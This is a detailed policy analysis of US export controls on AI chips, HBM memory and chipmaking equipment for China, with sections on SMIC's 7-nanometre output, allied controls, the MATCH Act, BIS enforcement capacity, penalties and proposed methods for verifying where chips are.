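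The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule of November 2026 kept the presumption but narrowed the ways around it. The Korean technology reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the rule closes both transistor-count routes to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The change is meant to stop Chinese-funded fronts in Southeast Asia from splitting designs into pieces below the limit.

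Small designers without BIS approval were the main users of these routes, and 이 expects Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies to suffer. A genuine Singaporean designer can apply for approval, but a Chinese one cannot, because BIS does not accept applicants headquartered in embargoed countries. Read literally, the rule means that TSMC now needs a licence even to supply phone chips to Xiaomi or Oppo. If those companies turned to SMIC, they would compete with Huawei for SMIC's production lines. The new restriction would not cover a front company registered in Japan with well-hidden owners.

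### Five months' notice

Huawei needed less deception to get memory. Until December 2024, Samsung could generally sell HBM to Chinese companies without a US licence, and it had plenty to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western AI chip designers. Patel and colleagues say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed that route by limiting memory bandwidth density, which is the speed at which a stack delivers data, in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres. Exporting a stack with a density above 2 to China requires a licence. The 910C reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes per second, or 400 gigabytes per second from each of its eight stacks. Each stack covers a little over 100 square millimetres, so its density is between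 3 and 4. The limit therefore covered even HBM2E, the older generation that made up most of Huawei's stockpile.

BIS announced the control on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December, but according to RAND, the chip industry had leaked the plan in July. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks in all, 7 million of them in the month between announcement and enforcement. Elsewhere they say the rush lasted a quarter, which is more plausible. Epoch AI allows five months to get from a blank memory wafer to a finished processor, so Samsung could hardly have made 7 million stacks in four weeks, but the July leak gave it time to build them.

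Those 7 million stacks are enough for about 875,000 910Cs, or 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Without the last-minute buying, Huawei would have had no memory to package with its TSMC dies.

BIS could have moved faster, as it did in 2022 to keep Chinese buyers from stockpiling. Only three companies outside China make HBM, so BIS might also have imposed the control by sending each of them a letter, then published the general rule later. In January 2025 BIS clarified that it can send such letters about foreign-made goods. Secrecy may have been difficult if Washington wanted South Korea's cooperation, and a sudden ban would have hurt Samsung. But because news of the control leaked five months early and the rule included a grace period, Huawei was able to get most of the HBM that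 the control was supposed to deny it.

The export control on HBM exempts memory already packaged with a processor. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday used this exemption to get around the control, by supplying China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. They believe the trade stopped after they exposed it, but do not rule out other channels.

### After the stockpile

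Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production that year shows how much of that memory Chinese supply can replace.

| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
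| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about a sixth of the total. Most of it comes from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and a little from the smaller XMC. In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which is close to Epoch AI's later figure.

They were less accurate in predicting that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, because they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR, whose memory is half as fast as the 910C's, for processing prompts, where slow memory matters less. This kept Huawei's chip output up, but half of its 2026 processors are poorly suited to generating answers.

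Beijing seems to agree that memory is the tightest constraint. In 2025 trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls. Patel and colleagues note that it did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and estimates used by Epoch AI have that rising to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is still two generations behind the best, and other Chinese chip designers want a share of it. But if CXMT roughly keeps to that schedule, the memory control will restrict Huawei most in 2026 and 2027 and less each year after.

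## Did the equipment controls hold back Chinese chipmaking?

Once Huawei has used up the dies TSMC made for it, most of its AI processors will have to come from SMIC, which prints them with Dutch machines. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 rule, and in late 2025 it still could not mass-produce anything finer. But it was making many more 7-nanometre chips, because Chinese companies had kept buying most of the foreign equipment they needed.

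### Printing fine lines with coarse light

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The wavelength of the light limits how close together the machine can print lines. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and are called immersion machines because they keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. In one exposure they can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres, but the tightest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip repeats about every 40. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a generation, not a measurement of any part of the chip.) EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough to print such wiring in a single exposure.

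A factory without EUV has to build up the pattern in stages, a technique called multipatterning. It can print every other line and then print again to fill the gaps, but the second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of its target or neighbouring wires will touch. It can also print one line, coat its sides with a thin film and etch away the original, which leaves two thinner lines. Doing this twice gives four. This second method avoids much of the alignment problem but requires far more deposition and etching.

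Each added step takes machine time and ruins some chips. If a process needed 40 extra steps and each spoiled 0.5% of the chips, only 82% would survive. Finer generations need more exposures, so both losses grow. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, then switched to EUV as it moved to finer generations. SMIC could also make 7-nanometre chips without EUV, but it could not make the switch.

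In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, ship any to China. The machines are also very hard to smuggle. Each has more than 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to ship, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official.

If SMIC had not been denied EUV machines, it would have received its first in 2019 and, with state support, would probably have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). That may overestimate SMIC, because EUV machines do not guarantee good chips. Samsung had them, but SemiAnalysis partly blamed the unimpressive performance of a Qualcomm chip that Samsung made in 2022 on the company's poor yield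 (the share of chips that work). Still, without the machines, SMIC could not find out how well it would have done with them.

### The 2022 rule and its factory test

BIS chose to let Chinese factories keep buying equipment for ordinary chips, and used two restrictions. It could have imposed a broader rule requiring a licence for every chipmaking machine that contains American technology, which in practice means every machine on the market.

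The first control is a list of tools useful only for making advanced chips. Sellers need a licence to send them anywhere in China. By 2025 the list covered more than three dozen kinds of tool. The second control, the factory test, covers any item subject to the EAR. Sellers need a licence if they know the item is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips (for logic, the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below).

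The controls had to rely mainly on the factory test, because few machines are useful only for advanced chips. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis of the December 2024 rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the other machines "node-agnostic". The same etching machine can work on a 28-nanometre chip for a car or a 7-nanometre chip for an AI server. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security forecast only 50 extra licence applications a year from the tool list and 25 from the factory test. It planned to refuse most of them, so sellers had little reason to apply.

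### What the factory test missed

A buyer could pass the test by lying. CSIS quotes SemiAnalysis's allegation that SMIC ordered tools for "28nm" production and used them for 7-nanometre chips. Most of these tools could plausibly be bought for a 28-nanometre line, so the seller could say it did not know their real use. Industry sources also told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had bought American equipment through shell companies and partners. BIS had suggested in 2022 that a seller using a distributor might get a written statement from the distributor that it understood the rules and would either report the end user later or apply for any licence itself.

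In December 2024 BIS added eight warning signs that sellers must check, including an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips and an order whose final user is unclear. These help with careless sellers and with buyers who disguise their orders poorly, but an order for an ordinary etching machine for a real 28-nanometre factory triggers none of them. BIS also cannot easily check where the machine ends up, because it needs the Chinese government's permission to inspect a factory in China, as IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* points out.

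The rules also treated buildings on the same site differently. In Shanghai, SMIC runs its most advanced factory, SN1, and an older one that makes much simpler chips on 200-millimetre wafers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, complained that the older factory could still buy equipment freely even though a bridge for moving wafers connected the two, according to Tom's Hardware. But advanced chips use only 300-millimetre wafers, so a machine built for smaller ones would be of little use in SN1. The bigger worry is a company that owns two 300-millimetre lines, one advanced and one supposedly not. McGuire suspects this at several new SMIC factories, which SMIC publicly describes as 28-nanometre sites.

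The US government approved some equipment sales even to known advanced chipmakers. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 but kept a permissive licensing policy for it and granted some licences. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, judged that American licensing had been "surprisingly loose" after October 2022 and that the setbacks to Chinese chipmaking were smaller than people had first expected.

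### The companies next door

The Entity List was supposed to cover buyers that the factory test missed, but it doesn't cover a new company until BIS adds it. McGuire names several factories linked to Huawei that BIS had not listed by November 2025, some of them across the street from listed ones. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's own network of factories spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing in 2022.

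*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, used sales records from the five largest toolmakers. It found the same five restricted Chinese companies among each toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. The committee did not accuse the toolmakers of breaking the law. Three of the five companies, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, came under restrictions only in December 2024, at the end of the period studied, when they already had their machines.

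The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to fix this with its affiliates rule of 30 September 2025. Under the rule, a company at least 50% owned by a listed company faced the same restrictions as its owner, and so did any company at least 50% owned by that subsidiary. Exporters had to investigate ownership rather than rely on checking names against the list. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

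The affiliates rule would cover ordinary subsidiaries but do less about Huawei's network, which does not depend on Huawei owning shares in the companies. SwaySure and PST, for example, belong to an agency of the Shenzhen city government that also owns SiCarrier, a toolmaker working closely with Huawei. The House committee warned that Chinese companies can cooperate without any formal corporate link.

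BIS has also used letters to individual companies, though it still has to identify a factory before it can send a letter about it. In 2026 it wrote to toolmakers about the foundry Hua Hong and its affiliate Huali, according to Inside Telecom's *Washington Uses ‘As-Informed' Letters to Kill China’s AI Hardware Flow*. Neither company was under formal sanctions, but Hua Hong was in a position to take over some of SMIC's work on Huawei's AI chips. McGuire had warned months earlier that Huali was developing a 7-nanometre process.

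### The Dutch and Japanese lists

American companies do not make the lithography machines that SMIC uses, and they compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition equipment. The United States therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls too. Both agreed in early 2023 to restrict advanced equipment. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch controls that September, nine and eleven months after the American rule. The two countries copied the American list of advanced tools much more closely than they copied the American factory test. The table follows McGuire's comparison from November 2025.

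| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools useful only for advanced chips | Licence needed for all of China | Much the same |
| Other tools for advanced factories | Licence needed for all of them | Licence needed for some |
| Servicing machines in advanced factories | Licence needed | Largely unrestricted |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Most of these companies are on the Entity List | Unrestricted, unless specially designed for a listed tool |

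Older immersion DUV machines are the most important omission from the control lists. Government officials told CSIS that the American limits cover machines at least as good as ASML's NXT:2000i. Patel and colleagues say that an earlier model, the NXT:1980, is "perfectly capable" of 7-nanometre work and that ASML could sell it to China, even to some SMIC factories. Factories making 28-nanometre chips also use such machines, so a ban would have affected ordinary chipmaking too.

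Lithography machines need regular servicing by specialists. American engineers left China's advanced factories in 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies kept staff on site, including at SMIC and Huawei. McGuire believes China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. If so, the Netherlands could reduce China's existing 7-nanometre capacity by stopping ASML from servicing them.

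Imported parts help Chinese toolmakers catch up. A chipmaking machine contains vacuum pumps, valves, power supplies and other complex subsystems, many of them available from several countries. When BIS added most Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List, it cut them off from American parts, but they could often design their machines around Japanese ones instead. Patel and colleagues add that Switzerland, where the valve maker VAT is based, has no controls on these parts.

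In December 2024 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to extend its controls to many foreign-made tools. The new version covers a machine if it contains even one chip made with American equipment, as every modern machine does. American toolmakers had been expanding production in places such as Malaysia, and this rule removed any doubt that the controls applied there. But BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so ASML could still sell from the Netherlands under Dutch rules.

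### What China bought in the meantime

Chinese companies used gaps in the controls to buy far more equipment than before. The earlier figures below are calculated from the House committee's figures for total sales in 2024 and their growth since 2022. The numbers for DUV machines come from McGuire.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China by the five largest toolmakers | about $23 billion | $38 billion |
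| China's share of their worldwide revenue | about 25% | 39% |
| ASML immersion DUV machines sold to China | 15–20 | 90 |

The sales figures cover company financial years and include servicing. They are still a fair guide to imports because these five companies have 80% to 85% of the world market, and China's own toolmakers had only a small share.

In 2024 China bought about 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands typically matched a new American restriction six months later or not at all, and that Japanese suppliers charged extra for rushed orders in the meantime. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not freely supply, while their total revenue in China grew by only half. These buyers apparently replaced American suppliers with Dutch and Japanese ones where they could.

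Some of this was ordinary growth, because China was building many factories for older chips, and most of the equipment probably went to them. But a factory that buys an immersion machine to make 28-nanometre chips can later use it to make 7-nanometre chips.

### SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

According to CSIS, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. They became famous in 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made. SemiAnalysis compared one of that processor's small cores with the same core in a Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a newer process, and found them about equal in speed and power use.

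In 2023 SemiAnalysis said SMIC's yield was good, but two years later Patel and colleagues, writing for the same newsletter, called the yields of its 7-nanometre processes poor. Chip size may explain much of the difference. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. If D were 0.2, 82% of phone processors measuring one square centimetre would be free of defects, compared with 26% for one of Huawei's AI dies, which measures 6.65 square centimetres. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, but larger dies would have lower yields whatever the rate. This gave SMIC a good commercial reason to make phone chips first.

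SMIC's bigger disappointment has been the number of wafers it processes. It once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but at the end of 2024 CSIS estimated the actual number was in the low tens of thousands.

| End of year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 45,000 |
| 2026 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 80,000 |

SMIC's own plans for 2026 may be more ambitious. The newsletter AI Central reports that the company meant to double its 7-nanometre capacity during the year.

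Even 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC's forecast capacity at the end of 2025, could make a lot of AI chips. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 of Huawei's large dies, and at a yield of 26% about 21 of them work. An Ascend 910C needs two working dies, so making a million 910Cs a year would take roughly 95,000 wafers, or 8,000 a month. That is less than a fifth of the forecast capacity.

US officials estimated a much lower output, of no more than 200,000 Huawei Ascend chips made in China in 2025, according to the House committee. Patel and colleagues thought this far too low. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, although Huawei lacked the memory to finish them all. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 fits their view better, because the dies from TSMC were due to run out around the middle of that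 year, leaving SMIC to supply the rest.

IAPS, by contrast, says China will make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026. If that is a count of chips, it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, because the House committee expected American companies to deploy about 14 million chips in the United States in 2025. IAPS may be comparing computing power, which would make the Chinese share smaller because each Chinese chip is weaker.

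SMIC has made less progress towards finer chips. ITIF (2025) reported in May that it was nearing the ability to make 5-nanometre chips. That November, McGuire said that China still could not make chips finer than 7 nanometres at scale. TSMC had meanwhile reached 2 nanometres. DUV machines can in principle make chips finer than 7 nanometres, but the extra exposures would raise costs and probably spoil many of the chips.

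### Chinese machines

China could escape the equipment controls by making its own machines. Chinese companies supplied 14% of the domestic equipment market in 2023, according to the House committee. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. Part of the jump between 2023 and 2024 could come from differences in how the two sources count. Chinese companies' share had reached 40% in equipment for etching and depositing thin films.

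CSIS thinks these gains probably reflect equipment for older chips. Sales of furnaces for a 28-nanometre line are weak evidence that a country can replace an ASML scanner. McGuire estimates that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no finer than 90 nanometres, a generation first sold in 2004.

Lithography is the main reason the equipment controls held back Chinese chipmaking. A 2015 government roadmap called for China to make immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. In October 2025 the House committee said that China had no commercially viable machine of either kind, although SMIC was reportedly testing a DUV prototype from a SiCarrier subsidiary.

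CSIS relays reports that former ASML engineers built an EUV prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, partly from components of older ASML machines bought second-hand. This is an achievement, but the prototype is far from a machine that can print thousands of wafers a week without breaking down. ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion getting EUV to market. Its chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, though ASML has an interest in telling Washington that its lead is safe. China may also need less time because it knows the method works and can hire people who have done it.

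### Stuck at 7 nanometres, or already there?

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, had said that the rules would shut down advanced production at SMIC and other Chinese logic chipmakers, but they did not. The Mate 60 Pro, which critics cite as evidence that the controls failed, does show that the rules fell short of this promise. But it is poor evidence that SMIC overcame the 2022 rule, since SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips before the rule existed and already owned the machines. TSMC had also shown that a factory could reach this generation with DUV alone.

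Defenders of the controls point out that SMIC has fallen further behind the leading chipmakers. In 2019 it was starting on 14-nanometre chips while the leaders were at 7, a lag of two generations. By late 2025 it was at 7 and TSMC was at 2, a lag of three. That is a real but modest loss for China, and most of it probably comes from the denial of EUV machines in 2019. SMIC already could not buy those machines when the October 2022 rules were issued, so the rules explain little of that part of the loss.

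The later rules are better judged by their effect on the number of chips produced. SMIC fell far short of its own expansion plans, which suggests the rules delayed it, though it might have fallen short anyway because large chips are hard to make without EUV. But by the end of 2025 Patel and colleagues expected memory, not SMIC's capacity, to limit Huawei's output of AI chips. If they are right, the equipment controls had by then stopped limiting how many logic dies Huawei could use, and were mainly keeping those dies a few generations behind.

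Relying on older transistors still puts China at a disadvantage, because they use more power and silicon for the same work. McGuire says that China's best AI chip had about 20% of the processing power of the best American one in late 2025, and calculates from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that this will fall to 4% by the end of 2027. Either company could fall behind its plans. Huawei can connect more chips to make up for weaker ones, but it has to make and power several times as many to keep up.

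### The fight over the MATCH Act

In April 2026 senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which is meant to bring allied equipment controls into line with American ones. McGuire had proposed a few months earlier that BIS do this by suspending the exemption for the 33 countries, so that American rules applied to Dutch and Japanese machines, and restoring it for each country that adopted equivalent controls. The United States used a similar approach in 2022 to build its coalition against Russia.

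The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since June. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media summary of a Politico report. Germany also has a stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

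Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." The best evidence for his view is the EUV denial, the most effective measure, which the Dutch government chose to adopt under American pressure. He also said that Europe's controls had no leakage. That may be true in the sense that companies follow the law, but after more than three years of talks the law still allowed ASML to service machines at SMIC. American companies have reason to resent losing customers to competitors with fewer restrictions.

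Compulsion could close these gaps faster, but it might make the Dutch less willing to help with the next restriction. Limits on new sales would also come late, because Chinese factories have already bought many DUV machines. A ban on servicing would still affect those machines.

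## Can the rules be enforced?

The MATCH Act would bring more companies under the same rules, but someone would still have to check that goods go where the paperwork says. The seller usually does this, relying largely on documents from the buyer. BIS itself can check only a small share of the trade. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks on buyers and shipments, covering all the kinds of products it controls. By December 2026 Congress was close to requiring a way to verify where exported AI chips are.

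### What the seller has to find out

Exporters classify their own products. For an AI chip, they calculate the TPP and performance density from the datasheet and compare them with the control list. They then file the shipment details electronically, and a government system issues a number as proof of filing, without anyone at BIS having to see the goods.

The exporter also has to find out who the customer is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual check, in which the exporter collects the customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compares them with a local business registry. The customer supplies almost all of this information. A front company set up to buy chips can have a real address and real incorporation papers, so it may pass without forging anything.

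BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business or a configuration that would not suit the stated location. An exporter who sees one must ask questions. Exporters also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

These duties help determine what counts as "knowledge" under the EAR. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* reports that BIS has applied the standard's "high probability" test in a $5.8 million settlement with an American company. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he believed the company "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. Because the test covers more than belief, a seller could say this honestly and still have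 broken the law if it knew diversion was likely or avoided finding out. This is not evidence that Nvidia did either.

The same standard protects Nvidia and the server makers if they don't know that a distributor's customers are diverting chips. Foreign resellers often know the most about the final buyer. They are also bound by the EAR, but American officials usually need a foreign government's help to see their records or arrest them.

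Nvidia could learn very little from a customer's billing address about where its chips were. In its fiscal 2025, the company billed $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The gap had an innocent explanation, since many customers handled their invoices centrally in Singapore.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026, two days after House lawmakers had questioned him privately for more than 11 hours, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and created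 a board committee on export controls.

### What BIS can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,786 checks made after shipment and only 54 made before a licence decision. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every advance check. The checks took place in 73 countries, an average of 25 in each, and BIS officers posted to American embassies and consulates made about 88% of them.

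Those officers and BIS's investigators cover far more than chips. BIS's list of convictions for autumn 2024 includes cases involving guns for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a stolen-vehicle scheme. In fiscal 2025 BIS also detained 705 shipments, seized 232 and sent 455 warning letters.

BIS had $87 million for enforcement that year, according to congressional testimony by Peters (2026), the assistant secretary in charge of it. Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore were about 270 times as large. The company at the centre of the Supermicro case bought $2.5 billion of servers, almost 30 times the enforcement budget. Peters called BIS's resources "spread thin" and said the volume and complexity of misuse outpaced them.

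In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency money from BIS. This was 10.5% of the bureau's total budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, which implies a total of about $190 million. Six Democratic senators called the decision illegal. The Trump administration soon changed its approach, asking for 123% more for enforcement in 2026 and $450 million for the whole bureau in fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $414.2 million, still more than twice the 2025 total, according to the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would be enough, and they also blame BIS's outdated technology. Even with more money, training investigators takes time.

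Licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, compared with 60 the year before and a legal benchmark of 90. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* also describes slower processing, which it attributes partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. These averages cover all products, so they are weak evidence about AI chip applications. Delay can tempt companies to break the rules. Kharon, a compliance-data company, describes an exporter, Coastal, that sold heavily to SMIC and did not wait for a licence because it feared delay.

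Approving more sales would not necessarily reduce the work of enforcement. Licences come with conditions that someone has to monitor, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out, so each H200 licence creates more work.

BIS has also put less effort into teaching companies the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach have slowed, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds that BIS is engaging less with industry. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before, but this only helps companies that know they need to ask, and BIS depends on sellers to do most of the checking.

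Visiting a data centre is not enough to establish whether chips are missing, because inspectors also need to know which chips should be there. BIS's export records show cumulative past shipments but not current stock, and most owners are not required to keep an inventory for BIS. Even full racks may not prove that the chips are present, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers.

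### Do the fines exceed the profits?

Peters told Congress that the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. He said this was too low to deter violators. The cases below led to the main recent penalties connected with Chinese technology companies.

| Company | Date | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | April 2023 | $300 million | Dealing with Huawei |
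| Cadence | July 2025 | $95 million | Exporting chip-design software and hardware to listed Chinese organisations |
| Exyte | January 2026 | $1.5 million | Causing the transfer of about $2.8 million of goods to SMIC |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | $252.5 million | Re-exporting chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company |

None of these cases concerned AI chips, which have come up mainly in criminal prosecutions. One of the four penalties, Seagate's, is the largest BIS has imposed, according to Fenwick's *BIS Report Highlights Increased U.S. Export Controls Enforcement*.

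Applied Materials settled together with its Korean subsidiary, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). BIS called the $252.5 million fine the legal maximum, which implies illegal sales of about $126 million. The company had relied on "substantial transformation", a customs test of whether work done in one country turns a product into a new one. BIS replied that the EAR contain no such test, according to Torres Trade Law. Applied Materials also accepted two annual audits and further staff training.

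A fine of twice the sale exceeds the profit on it, but whether it deters a company also depends on the chance of being caught. If the profit is half the sale price, the maximum fine is four times the profit, so violations are still profitable on average unless BIS catches and fully fines more than one in four. A smuggler who resells chips for double what they cost, the top of Epoch AI's range, has this margin. Epoch AI's central assumption is that prosecutors and reporters detect about 25% of smuggling. The share that BIS fines in full must be lower, since a newspaper story does not always lead to a fine.

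BIS often settles for much less than the maximum penalty. Exyte, a German engineering and procurement company, paid about 54% of the value of the goods. At that rate, the imaginary seller would profit unless BIS caught more than nine sales in ten, though Exyte's own profit was probably far less than half the price of the goods. Exyte's Shanghai affiliate admitted the conduct. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026) explains that the violation was "causing" someone else's illegal transfer. BIS can therefore also fine companies that arrange a shipment without making it.

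Besides fining companies, BIS can take away their right to export, and the people charged in the Supermicro case face up to 20 years in prison. These threats matter a great deal to an American executive but less to a foreign broker who stays out of reach of US authorities, or to a front company with no other business to lose.

Peters pointed out that the arms-export law allows fines of up to about $1.2 million per violation. Matching that limit would change little for large sales, because the current maximum fine, twice the value of the sale, is already higher for any sale above $600,000. It would matter more for smaller sales, such as a single eight-chip server worth about $270,000, for which the maximum is now $540,000.

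BIS says penalties, including criminal ones, rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that too many companies had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this had changed dramatically, according to Torres Trade Law. The totals are not evidence of that change, because they depend mostly on whether a big case ends in a given year. Cadence accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025, and Seagate's fine in 2023 was almost as large as the entire $324 million total for 2025.

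### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS or private companies could introduce within about a year. The table gives their effectiveness ratings.

| Method | What it would catch | What it takes on trust | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping papers | Direct sales to banned buyers; quantities that do not match | The papers are genuine | Low |
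| Visiting the data centre | Missing or dummy servers | The inventory and the hosts' identities | High |
| Fixed cameras | Chips removed after installation | The video is real | Medium |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Missing servers at sites without cameras | Staff are showing the right site, live | Medium |
| Demanding the return of random chips | Chips that have left the country | The ownership register; the chip is not a relabelled substitute | High |
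| Measuring network delay | Chips running in the wrong country | The chip's secret key and the servers that test it | High |
| Deeper customer checks | Hidden owners and front companies | Corporate databases are complete | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Exporters who skipped checks or looked away | Exporters report every large customer | Medium |
| Comparing the stated use with the buyer's business | Orders that make no sense for the buyer | The business is not itself a front | Low |
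| Auditing cloud providers' allocations | Customers using more computing power than allowed | The provider's logs; customers are not splitting their use among providers | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results. "High" means hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer with state backing. That rating seems too high for site visits, given the dummy servers, although an inspector who switches on a few machines would be much harder to fool.

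The most original idea is random returns, in which BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If the owner had diverted a tenth of its chips, 20 random requests would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. Removing chips is a nuisance, but data centres already do it when chips need replacing. One American supercomputing centre had to replace about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s each year. The main obstacle is that BIS has no register of who owns each chip, and building one that covers resales would require foreign governments' help.

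Auditing cloud providers has become more relevant since Avellar and Grunewald wrote, because the November 2026 rule limits how much computing power a data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence. Avellar and Grunewald proposed adding up the calculations each customer performs, but the rule limits capacity, so an auditor would instead have to check how many chips the provider had set aside for a customer and who ultimately owned that customer.

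Many of the methods would use private auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid the auditors, BIS would also have to guard against lenient ones. Inspections of declared sites can also miss undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections relied heavily on visits to known facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

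### Finding a chip by its delay

The delay method uses the speed of light to work out the farthest a chip can be from a trusted "landmark" server. The server sends the chip a challenge that can be answered only with that chip's secret key, and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from the Malaysian state of Johor, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Johor over fibre.

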